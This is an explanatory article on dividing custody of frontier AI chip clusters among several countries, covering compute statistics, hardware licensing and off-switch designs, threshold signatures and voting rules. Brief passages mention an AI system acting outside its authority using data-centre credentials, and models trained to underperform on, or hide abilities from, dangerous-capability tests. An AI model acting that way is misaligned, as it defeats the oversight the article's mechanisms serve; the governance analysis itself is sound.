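# Multi-Party Control of Frontier AI Compute: Dividing Custody Among Countries to Prevent Unilateral Use

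## Frontier compute and the problem of unilateral use

Multi-party control of frontier AI compute is a proposed arrangement in which several countries share the power to decide whether the largest clusters of AI chips may run and what they may be used for. "Frontier compute" means clusters large enough to train the most capable AI models or to run them at scale. "Custody" means the practical power to decide what a cluster or a model does, regardless of who legally owns it. At present, one company under one government usually has custody of a whole cluster. Multi-party control would divide custody so that no government, company or faction could use a cluster in ways its partners had not agreed to.

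Multiparty control of frontier compute is still a proposal. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list multiparty control of training runs among possible means of enforcement, and warn that some of the mechanisms they discuss still need fundamental research. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, expert estimates for the hardware that rival states would need to trust one another's chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

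### Chips, clusters and models

An AI chip is a processor suited to the arithmetic of neural networks. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. They suit AI because they perform many calculations in parallel, according to Prospect's *Who cares where chips come from?* (2026). One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI.

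A cluster is a set of chips that work as one system. Sastry and colleagues use the word even for chips that are far apart. But companies mostly put the chips together in large data centres, because chips working on the same model have to exchange data, which is less efficient over longer distances.

Training uses data to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, over and over until the model does its task well. Inference is running the finished model, which uses the weights to turn a question into an answer. The cost of training is large and does not depend on how many people later use the model, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*). A complete copy of the weights is enough to run a model without repeating the training, and copying a file costs little.

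Custody has to cover both inference and research and development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about equally between the two. In 2024, most of the research and development share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern is typical, a rule that required foreign consent only for the final training run would not cover most of a developer's computing.

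### Why compute looks governable

Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects, and few firms can make the best ones. Sastry and colleagues argue from this contrast that outsiders can detect compute, its owner can exclude others from it, and inspectors can count it. They add that a small number of actors dominate several steps of production. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

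AI computing capacity is usually counted in H100-equivalents, named after a chip from the American firm Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates them by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and the links between chips, which both matter for inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, capacity for "agentic" inference, in which models carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while rated computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A treaty limit in H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in agentic capacity.

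Large clusters are hard to hide, chiefly because they use so much electricity. OpenAI's fleet had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares with the demand of roughly 1.5 million American homes. But public knowledge has large gaps. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch AI's list of more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction in July 2026, came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which leaves about 73% unlisted.

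Excluding a country from frontier compute also works only partly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a figure it reached both by counting chips and by working back from what Chinese models need, but it claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

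These gaps weaken divided custody less than they weaken export controls, because a cluster that several states have declared and jointly secured is easy to find and count. However, a member could still use chips outside the cluster to do alone what the agreement forbids it to do inside.

### Where the compute stands and who runs it

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI published these shares in October 2026, based on customs records. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the United States' share of the compute added in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It also reports that China has about 18% of the chips by number, but that many are weaker models.

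A November 2025 blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, published through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, put the American share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Its counts for October 2025 total only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the blueprint's percentages must come from a small sample. The customs figures deserve more weight because they are newer and cover far more, though the two sources nearly agree on the American share.

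Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated from its data on chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. But the companies that build the most capable models often rent their compute. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five leading developers were using in December 2025 and lists the main owners of the chips.

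| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI itself |

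One party can host a compute cluster, another can own it and a third can use it, and the three are sometimes in different countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of China's compute in data centres abroad. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), which covers 47 countries and territories, concludes that the location of a firm's headquarters or plant in a country does not establish that the government controls what the firm does.

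All these figures go out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### Who could act alone

Unilateral use is one party's use of a cluster or model without the consent that an agreement requires. A company that trains a model in Tennessee today is not engaged in unilateral use in this sense, because it has made no agreement to get consent from countries such as France or Japan.

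Once a promise exists, the most obvious party to suspect of breaking it is the host state, the country where the data centre stands. It can send officials into the site and control the power supply, though its legal authority over foreign-owned sites varies. The operating company does not need force, because its staff hold the administrators' credentials and decide every day which jobs run. When computing is rented, the landlord and the tenant each hold part of the control. Microsoft, for instance, runs copies of OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI shares in the revenue but has no operational control over that computing.

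A faction inside a government or a company is harder to guard against, because its orders look like legitimate ones. If a state holds a cryptographic key, its signature is valid whether the person who authorised it is the elected minister or an officer who has just arrested the minister. Rules among states do not address this problem unless each state also divides control of its own key internally.

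The last possible user is an AI system that acts outside its authority. Inside a data centre, such a system would need only credentials that the machines accept, not soldiers or a court order. Requiring signatures from outside the building would create at least one obstacle that the system could not overcome with its own credentials.

Countries without frontier clusters worry about more than unilateral use. Abecassis and colleagues also fear that the leading states will restrict service or keep the best capabilities for themselves. This problem calls for a different remedy, because keys that stop a state from running a model alone do not require it to run the model for its partners.

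### Five states, and four things to divide

Suppose that five states, A to E, jointly own one frontier cluster. Each hosts a fifth of the chips and holds one of five cryptographic keys. The chips are supposed to run only when enough of the states have signed. If the cluster were as large as Anthropic's estimated use at the end of 2025, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, each state would host about 240,000. No such group exists, and in reality one country has 72% of the compute, but equal shares make the reasoning easier to follow.

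The states could divide permission to run the cluster among themselves. Each state would then be a key-holder, meaning that its signature counts towards that permission, and a k-of-n rule would set how many of the n key-holders must sign. If k is greater than one, A cannot lawfully start the cluster with only its own signature. Whether A can start it unlawfully depends on the lock that checks the signatures, and A's engineers can spend as long as they want working on the chips in A.

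This is a reason to divide the sites as well. If all the chips were in A, the other four states would hold keys, but A could break the lock and have every machine. With a fifth of the chips in each country, a government that breaks the lock on its own territory has only that fifth, and its former partners have the rest.

But a fifth of the machines may be enough to run the model if they hold a full copy of the weights. If the model is divided, each site stores and runs only part of it, so A's chips hold only some of the weights, even when unlocked. This protects a finished model but does not stop A from training another on the chips it has seized.

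Supply is the remaining thing to divide, and the only one that affects clusters outside the agreement. At present it gives a few countries leverage over everyone else. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence before anyone supplies chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. According to ChinaTalk, existing providers have ninety days to obtain licences or face future export restrictions. The penalty applies to later deliveries, and this method is limited because withholding new chips does not switch off the old ones. The rule also shows why the five states would want to divide control of supply. If A's firms controlled it, A could deny the other four sites replacements while it equipped a private cluster.

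That private cluster is a serious difficulty for the whole scheme, because perfect control over 1.2 million H100-equivalents would restrain A very little if A could freely buy another 1.2 million. Broadcom, a supplier of Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is more than the entire cluster in the example.

### Preventing a use and detecting it

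An arrangement prevents a use if the machines will not run the work without the required consent, and detects it if the work goes ahead but the other parties find out. Much of the literature on verification concerns detection, which is technically easier. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that could be added to existing hardware to report remotely how much electricity the chips draw and how they communicate. These devices could show B, C, D and E that A's chips were busy, but they could not show what the chips were computing or stop the work.

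The value of detection depends on how long the forbidden act takes. A large training run occupies a cluster for weeks or months, and partners who learn of it early can still protest, cut off deliveries or threaten to leave. The prospect of discovery may also deter A from starting. Inference leaves less time to respond. If A already holds complete weights and working chips, it can use the model immediately, for example in a cyberattack, and its partners may learn of it only after the damage is done.

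Prevention therefore matters most for finished models, but it requires much stronger hardware security. The lock has to hold against a government that possesses the chips and can sacrifice some of them to learn how to open the rest. A lock that stops A from acting alone also creates a political problem, because the others can withhold their signatures when A wants to run something harmless or urgent. Each of the five would have to accept that its partners could idle machines on its own territory.

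## Permission keys held in several countries

Countries can use digital signatures to divide permission to run a cluster. Each user has two linked numbers: a secret private key for signing messages, and a public key that lets anyone check those signatures but not forge new ones. If states A to E each hold a private key, and every chip in their cluster contains the five public keys, each chip can count how many of the five states have agreed to let it run.

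Such a chip stops or slows down unless it has an operating licence, which is a signed, time-limited permission. The time limit matters because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. If the chip ran until it was told to stop, its owner could block the order and keep it running forever. A chip that needs a new licence every few days will stop or slow down when its licence expires, even if the owner has cut it off from the outside world.

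### One licence, step by step

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip of this kind down to the number of transistors. It does not specify who grants permission, so the five states can take that role.

Each state generates its own public and private keys inside a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs with the private key without releasing it. The states give their public keys to the chip designer, who builds them into the circuit so that nobody can replace one state's key with a second key from another after the chip leaves the factory. But the states also cannot replace a stolen key on existing chips. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, so that one theft does not expose every chip.

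When the chip needs permission, it generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it as a request. The chip's owner can pass the request on by any channel, including a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device. In Petrie's design the request does not describe the work, so if the states want to judge each job, the owner has to attach a description, and the signatures have to cover it.

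Each state that agrees signs a message containing the nonce. The chip checks the signatures against its stored public keys, then checks that the nonce is the one it has just generated. Without the second check, the owner could save one licence and reload it every day. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long, and he puts the chance that a new one matches an old one at about 10⁻²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences.

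If both checks succeed, the chip adds a fixed amount to a stored allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the chip performs. When it reaches zero again, essential circuits stop working.

An earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), uses serial numbers instead of nonces. Each licence names one chip, and the chip accepts only a licence with a higher serial number than the last one it used. Because these licences are not tied to a fresh request, an owner can stockpile them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that before issuing more licences, regulators require attestation, a statement signed by the hardware, that the chip has used up its old ones.

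His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which is about six days at two billion cycles a second. If A seizes its fifth of the cluster just after the chips have loaded new licences, it can run a finished model there for almost a week without its partners' consent and without breaking any lock. Shorter licences would reduce this time, but then a damaged cable or a faulty signing device could halt legitimate work. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a lost connection.

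### Sharing the power to sign

Suppose at least three of the five states must agree. The simplest method is a multisignature, in which each state signs separately and the chip counts the valid signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program that does this for software updates, and the same check would work for licences. The program discards signatures from anyone not on the list of approved signers, ignores repeat signatures from the same signer, and accepts the update once it has found the required number of valid signatures. Everyone can see afterwards which states signed.

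Another method starts from secret sharing, which splits a secret number so that any three of five holders can rebuild it but two learn nothing. Take the secret 7 and hide it in the formula

f(x) = 7 + 6x + 3x²

where 6 and 3 are random numbers and only the remainder after division by 17 counts. Each state receives one value of the formula as its share:

| State | x | f(x) | Share (remainder after division by 17) |
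|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 31 | 14 |
| C | 3 | 52 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 79 | 11 |
| E | 5 | 112 | 10 |

Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three states can calculate the secret, which is the curve's value at x = 0. A, B and C calculate 3 × 16 − 3 × 14 + 1 = 7. B, C and D use different multipliers and get 6 × 14 − 8 × 1 + 3 × 11 = 109, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. A and B on their own know only that the secret is 6 plus C's share. C's share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too. Real systems do the same arithmetic with numbers about 77 digits long.

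Secret sharing by itself is suitable for backing up a key but not for granting daily permission, because once three states have rebuilt the private key, whoever holds it can sign alone from then on. Threshold signatures avoid this. Each state uses its share to compute a partial signature, and any three partial signatures combine into one ordinary signature. The complete private key never exists on any machine, provided that the states created their shares jointly rather than receiving them from one dealer.

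With a threshold signature, the chip stores one public key and makes one check, however many states take part. The group can also change its membership without changing the chips, by issuing new shares of the same private key. But if three states keep copies of their old shares, they can still sign together, and no inspector can prove that a government has erased its old share. An ordinary threshold signature also does not show which states agreed, so the states would need a separate record to hold one another to account.

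### Where the check happens

Petrie's 2024 design needs no new hardware. It is a version of offline licensing, which Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, had described earlier. Petrie puts the licence check and the regulators' public keys in the firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. He estimated that a proof of concept might take three months. He also suggested that several regulators, or two thirds of an approved group, could sign each licence.

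Firmware has a particular weakness when the key-holders are states, because a government that can give orders to the chip's manufacturer would not need the other four signatures. The chip accepts any sufficiently recent firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so whoever controls the manufacturer's key can issue firmware with a different list of key-holders or with no licence check.

The versions also differ in what happens on expiry. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Petrie's chips halt, while those in RAND's version fall back to 1% of their performance. On a cluster of 1.2 million H100-equivalents, that still leaves the equivalent of 12,000 H100s, enough to run many copies of a finished model.

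The 2025 design moves the check from firmware into the circuits and repeats it thousands of times across each chip. Each "security block" controls a small but necessary function, such as a switch that sends data left or right according to the first digit of its address. If blocks without a licence disable their functions, the chip produces wrong results. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks while leaving the functions they control intact.

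The blocks would take up little room on a chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. They would take up about the same share of its area if their transistors were as dense as the rest. Requiring signatures from several key-holders would add little circuitry, because a block can check three signatures one after another with the same circuit.

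Issuing the licences is a bigger job, because the five states' cluster would have about 12 billion blocks if every chip were an H100. With two licences per block each day, every signing state would have to produce about 280,000 signatures a second. The states could reduce the load by signing one digest that covers millions of requests, but each block would then need extra circuitry. Either way, computers would do the signing, and a government would consent through the instructions it had given them.

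A security block can count operations but can't identify their purpose. The guarantee processor, a security chip proposed by Petrie and colleagues, would have the information to do so. It would share a tamper-proof enclosure with an AI chip and sit between that chip and everything else, with access to all data and instructions going in or out. It could encrypt and sign what leaves the chip, check whether the work follows agreed rules, and block work that breaks them.

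Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which takes about 1/192 of that chip's computing power. The processor also needs a reliable clock so that a licence can expire on a fixed date. If the licence instead allowed a set number of clock cycles, an owner could save them up by leaving the chip idle. The best place for the processor is on the AI chip itself, but chip designers would have to build it in. Petrie and Aarne think other companies could put it in the network card that each AI chip uses to exchange data with distant ones.

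All five states would have to trust this processor, including those whose industries had no part in making it. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen processors. They also suggest installing processors from three manufacturers side by side and using the majority result. Three states could then each supply one, although a dishonest supplier would have a new opportunity to sabotage the chip.

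Updates would let the states change the rules on installed chips, which they could not do if the keys and checks were fixed in the circuit. Each licence can specify the oldest version of the rules that the processor may run, so a chip soon stops working if its operator skips an update. But an update can also change the list of signers. If three signatures were enough for every update, A, B and C could remove D and E from the list. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update.

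Ansari compares the designs and favours the guarantee processor for international verification, because a single enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks. He also notes that this design creates a single point of failure, and that the published literature has not established how much it would slow the chip.

### One chip, one job or every chip

A signature can permit one chip, one job, or every chip in the world to run. The scope chosen determines what the key-holders can prevent and whom they can favour.

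If the states license each chip separately, as in both of Petrie's designs, they can withhold licences from stolen chips or from a member that has broken the agreement. But a licence doesn't limit what the chip is used for. State A could get licences for medical research and then use the chips to train a model for cyberattacks.

Requiring permission for each job would close that gap. Sastry and colleagues propose chips that start work only when all parties have cryptographically signed the workload. The signatures would have to cover a digest of the program, its settings and its data, or A could get approval for one program and run another. Since experiments use most of the computing in AI research, the states would face a constant stream of requests. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a specific licence only for risky actions such as very large training runs. A permanent "baseline"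 set of rules would let small clusters, and models already signed as safe, run without one. Any mistake in the baseline would be hard to correct, since no one could force users to update it.

Developers can evade a size threshold by splitting a large run into small ones, so the chips have to keep a joint count. Petrie and Aarne show that a simple running total counts some operations twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the first chip adds the second's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the true figure is 3,000. In their solution, each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed to the data. For a million chips, the list takes up only about 30 megabytes.

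A developer could still export a half-trained model and bring it back disguised as new data. Petrie and Aarne propose delaying data of unexplained origin. They calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months.

In *d/acc* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests equipping industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies all sign every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military affiliation, and their signatures would cover every chip at once. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for one or two years if AI seemed close to causing a catastrophe.

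Buterin's signatures are device-independent, so the same three work on every chip. The signers could publish them, and he suggests that chips might require proof of publication on a blockchain, a public record that no single party can rewrite. Nobody could then authorise one device without authorising all the others. Buterin wants this because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from rules that rely on law alone. If A's military used these chips, it would have to stop using them when everyone else did.

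The same property makes the scheme of little use against a single offender. If A trains a forbidden model, its partners can stop A's chips only by persuading a signer to withhold the weekly signature, which would also stop their own four fifths of the cluster and all similar hardware elsewhere. A could reasonably expect them not to do this for anything short of a disaster. Requiring a separate licence for each chip as well as the weekly signature would let the partners stop A alone, but whoever issued the licences could again favour some countries over others.

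Device-independent signatures also have a technical drawback. A signature that works on every chip cannot contain one chip's nonce, so each chip needs another way to distinguish this week's signatures from old ones, either a clock that the owner cannot turn back or a stored week number that can only increase.

| Design | Where the check happens | What the signatures permit | Without new signatures |
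|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing (Petrie, 2024; RAND) | Firmware, in Petrie's version | Any use of one chip | Chip halts (Petrie) or runs at 1% (RAND) |
| Security blocks (Petrie, 2025) | Thousands of circuits across the chip | Any use of one chip, up to an allowance | Essential circuits stop |
| Guarantee processor (Petrie and colleagues) | A second processor sealed in with the chip | General use, a class of work or one training run | Chip stops or falls back to baseline rules |
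| Multiparty control (Sastry and colleagues) | Modified chip hardware and software | One workload | The workload does not start |
| Weekly signatures (Buterin) | A trusted chip in industrial AI hardware | All use of all devices for a week | All devices stop |

For the five states, permission per job comes closest to preventing uses that the partners have not agreed to. Permission per chip would still be useful as a sanction, because it lets the partners stop a member's whole site.

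### What a key-holder must know

Before country B signs for a training run in country A, it needs enough information to judge the run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the file a company might submit to its own regulator before a large run. It would contain evidence of the capabilities and risks the company expects, details of its information security, and its plans for testing the model. Foreign key-holders would also want to know who will receive the finished weights and where those people may run them, because A could later misuse a model even if training it was harmless.

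Much of this information is sensitive. Sastry and colleagues warn that details of a run may be commercial secrets, so the parties would have to define carefully what voters can see. They suggest researching zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A could then prove that a run stays below 10²⁶ operations without disclosing the model's design.

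A guarantee processor could verify some of the file in a similar way. According to Petrie and colleagues, it could confirm the amount of computing, show that the training data match an agreed digest, and test the model without showing the weights to the examiner or the questions to the developer. Developers have already built a prototype of this two-way private testing on existing hardware.

The hardware could not establish A's intentions. Petrie and colleagues concede that their system cannot determine who really benefits from a piece of work, and that "safe" may have no definition precise enough for a machine to check. Developers might also train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. B would therefore sign based on verified numbers and A's unverified account of what the model is for.

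### Nuclear locks and the internet's root key

Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links as the precedent for multiparty control. These locks on nuclear weapons require several authorised people to unlock a weapon before anyone can use it. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. The weapons were on other countries' soil, but Washington wanted to keep the decision to use them. As with the five states' chips, whoever holds the weapon still needs permission to use it.

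The United States alone controls the codes for its nuclear weapons, so requiring two American officers to act together protects against a rogue officer but does not restrain the American government. Keeping a cluster locked is also more expensive than keeping a weapon locked. Weapons stay locked almost all the time without anyone losing money, but a cluster's owners would lose money every hour it was locked, so its key-holders would be under constant pressure to sign.

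The internet's domain-name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, comes closer to the routine a cluster would need. A chain of signatures that starts from a single root key protects the system from forged answers. About four times a year, ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, holds a public ceremony at one of two secure sites and uses the root key to sign the working keys for the next three months. Each site has seven volunteers from different countries. At least three must take part, because they hold the physical keys to the boxes containing the smartcards that activate the signing device. Seven other people hold cards for the encrypted backup, and any five can help restore it.

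ICANN's key ceremonies show that an international group can grant permission on schedule for years. When the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling in April 2020, several of them sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who held the ceremony with the volunteers' agreement and signed enough material for nine months. The internet kept working, but for that ceremony one organisation had everything it needed to sign. Both sites are also in the United States, and the signing devices there contain the complete private key, so the key is within reach of one government even though access is divided among people from several countries. Five states that wanted stronger protection than this would have to keep their signing devices on their own territory.

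### How close the designs are to use

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. He gave multiparty control of training runs the lowest rating, "speculative", and wrote that no prototype existed. The open problems he lists are how to manage the keys, what to do when a signer does not respond, who chooses the signers, and how much delay the approvals would add.

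The rating covers the whole arrangement, but its parts are at very different stages of development. Checking signatures from several parties is routine, and Petrie and Aarne's program for it fits on a page. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Ansari puts off-switches built into the hardware one class higher than multiparty control, as needing research and development, because nobody has shown that they would withstand a state that has the chips.

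Estimates of the time required depend on how much new hardware a design needs. In 2024, Petrie thought a firmware update could bring licences to existing chips within a year. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. To get joint control sooner, the five states would have to begin with firmware and accept that the manufacturer, and any government that could command it, held a key of its own.

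## How many consents to require, and what happens on disagreement

The states have to decide how many signatures the chips should require. Under a k-of-n rule, a run goes ahead if at least k of the n key-holders sign, so blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals. If three of the five states A to E must sign, two refusals still leave three possible signers, but a third stops the run. The number of states needed to run and the number needed to block always add up to n + 1, or six in this example. Requiring more signatures to prevent a few states from running the cluster on their own therefore also reduces the number of states needed to block a run.

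If all five states must sign, A cannot use the cluster alone, but any one state can shut it down by refusing. If one signature is enough, A can approve any use on its own, and the cluster shuts down only if all five refuse.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest the any-one-may-sign rule for operating licences, under which a licence from any one of several major states is enough. They worry that a government that controlled the licences could use them to disable the chips of people or countries it disliked. Their rule protects against unilateral shutdown because those states must all agree before they can disable anyone's chips. Ansari describes an earlier proposal by Petrie and colleagues that would protect against unilateral use instead, by requiring approval from a majority of governments or from all of them.

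Governments already worry about shutdown. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that when the United States blocked access to Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic, foreign reaction centred on Washington's "kill switch" over the model. A rule requiring only one party's signature would protect foreign data centres from a similar order against their chips, but it would not oblige a company to supply its model.

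The five states could also set different thresholds for different kinds of work. One signature might be enough to run a model that all five had already approved, while a new frontier training run might need four. The chips would then have to distinguish the two kinds of work, which requires something like a guarantee processor.

### The cost of mistakes

Suppose each state has a 10% chance of signing for a dangerous run that it should have refused, and a 10% chance of refusing a harmless run that it should have approved. Suppose also that the states make their mistakes independently. If three signatures are required, the chance that a bad run passes is

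10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

The terms give the chances that exactly three, four or five states wrongly sign. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| Signatures required | Refusals needed to block | Bad run passes | Good run blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
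| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring a fourth signature lowers the chance of passing a bad run by 0.81 percentage points and raises the chance of blocking a good one by 7.29 points, nine times as much. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the fourth signature is worthwhile only if passing a bad run does more than nine times as much harm as blocking a good one. A fifth is worthwhile only if it does more than 729 times as much harm. If just one proposal in a hundred is bad, these thresholds rise to about 900 and 72,000. Even then, a run that could produce a weapon of mass destruction might justify four signatures, but an ordinary experiment would not.

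If the states judged a resubmitted run afresh each time, a bad run would have an even chance of passing within about 81 attempts under a three-signature rule and about 1,500 under a four-signature rule. Resubmission would also give wrongly rejected good runs another chance, so it favours the higher threshold. The states could reduce the risk of a bad run eventually passing by refusing to reconsider a run unless something about it had changed.

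### Allies, pressure and shared evidence

States do not judge independently. A state that proposes a run will sign for it, and it may have allies or clients that sign whatever it asks. The next table shows how the chance of passing a bad run changes if A is certain to sign and each state outside its control still has a 10% chance of signing wrongly.

| Situation | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
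| All five judge independently | 0.86% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| A proposes the run | 5.2% | 0.37% | 0.01% |
| A also controls B's vote | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| A also controls the votes of B and C | 100% | 19% | 1% |

Under a three-signature rule, A can run anything it likes if it has two dependable allies. Alliances also make blocking easier, because under a four-signature rule two allies can block a run by refusing together, which neither could do alone.

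Even states with no political ties can make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose all five use the same set of tests, and in 1% of bad runs the model hides a dangerous ability from those tests. At least that 1% will pass no matter how many signatures the rule requires. More signatures would help catch these runs only if some states ran their own tests.

### Changing the rules

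The states must also decide who can change the rules the chips enforce. Aarne and Petrie propose a small group of "approvers", made up of major states or blocs, who must all sign any change. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, for example three months, and chips that have not received a new version then lock. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, a majority can extend the current one.

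Suppose the five states are the approvers and their current rules expire on 31 March. In March, D refuses to sign a new version. A, B and C can sign an extension to the end of June, so D can prevent the new rules but cannot stop the cluster. If C, D and E all refused the extension, the chips would lock.

Requiring unanimity for rule changes prevents some states from writing rules against the others. But it also lets any one state veto a new safety restriction, so the state most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can become. Aarne and Petrie expect a larger group to be slower and, in general, more tolerant of risk. Unanimity can therefore protect dangerous uses when it applies to rule changes, even though it restrains use when it applies to licences.

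If software versions had no expiry date, a state could delay installing a new restriction on its own chips until everyone else had installed it, and then be the only one able to do what the restriction forbids. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions expire after perhaps a month, so that the approvers can fix faults quickly, and that versions last longer once the software is stable.

Expiry makes blackmail possible if there is no way to extend the old rules. In the worst case, a state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign any update and wait for everyone else's chips to stop. Letting a majority extend the rules prevents this among five states unless at least two others also refuse. Among three approvers, however, any two could still blackmail the third.

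Making extensions too easy would also be a mistake. If a single signature were enough, A could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its data centres, whose chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Partners could require chips to attest which version they were running, but A might claim that any chips that didn't report had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research.

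The main alternative to requiring unanimous approval is a supermajority vote, in which larger states could have more votes and some multinational companies might even negotiate a vote. Aarne and Petrie warn that other members could then combine against a major state, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that it mainly uses until it agrees to share its technology. If a change requires k of n votes, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block it alone, not n − k as they say. For example, if a change requires five of seven votes, a state with two votes leaves the others with the five they need, so it needs three to block the change. Major states would probably insist on having enough votes to block changes. But some might give that up to restrain whichever state became too powerful, provided none of them could predict which state it would be.

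Disagreement would do less damage if chips whose rules had expired fell back on the permanent baseline rules instead of locking. Hospitals and businesses could then keep using AI while governments argued about new training runs. Aarne and Petrie think this fallback might make majority extension unnecessary, and might make states more willing to risk being outvoted. But they expect major powers would still refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. They also expect that the first guarantee processors would be unable to support a fallback ruleset.

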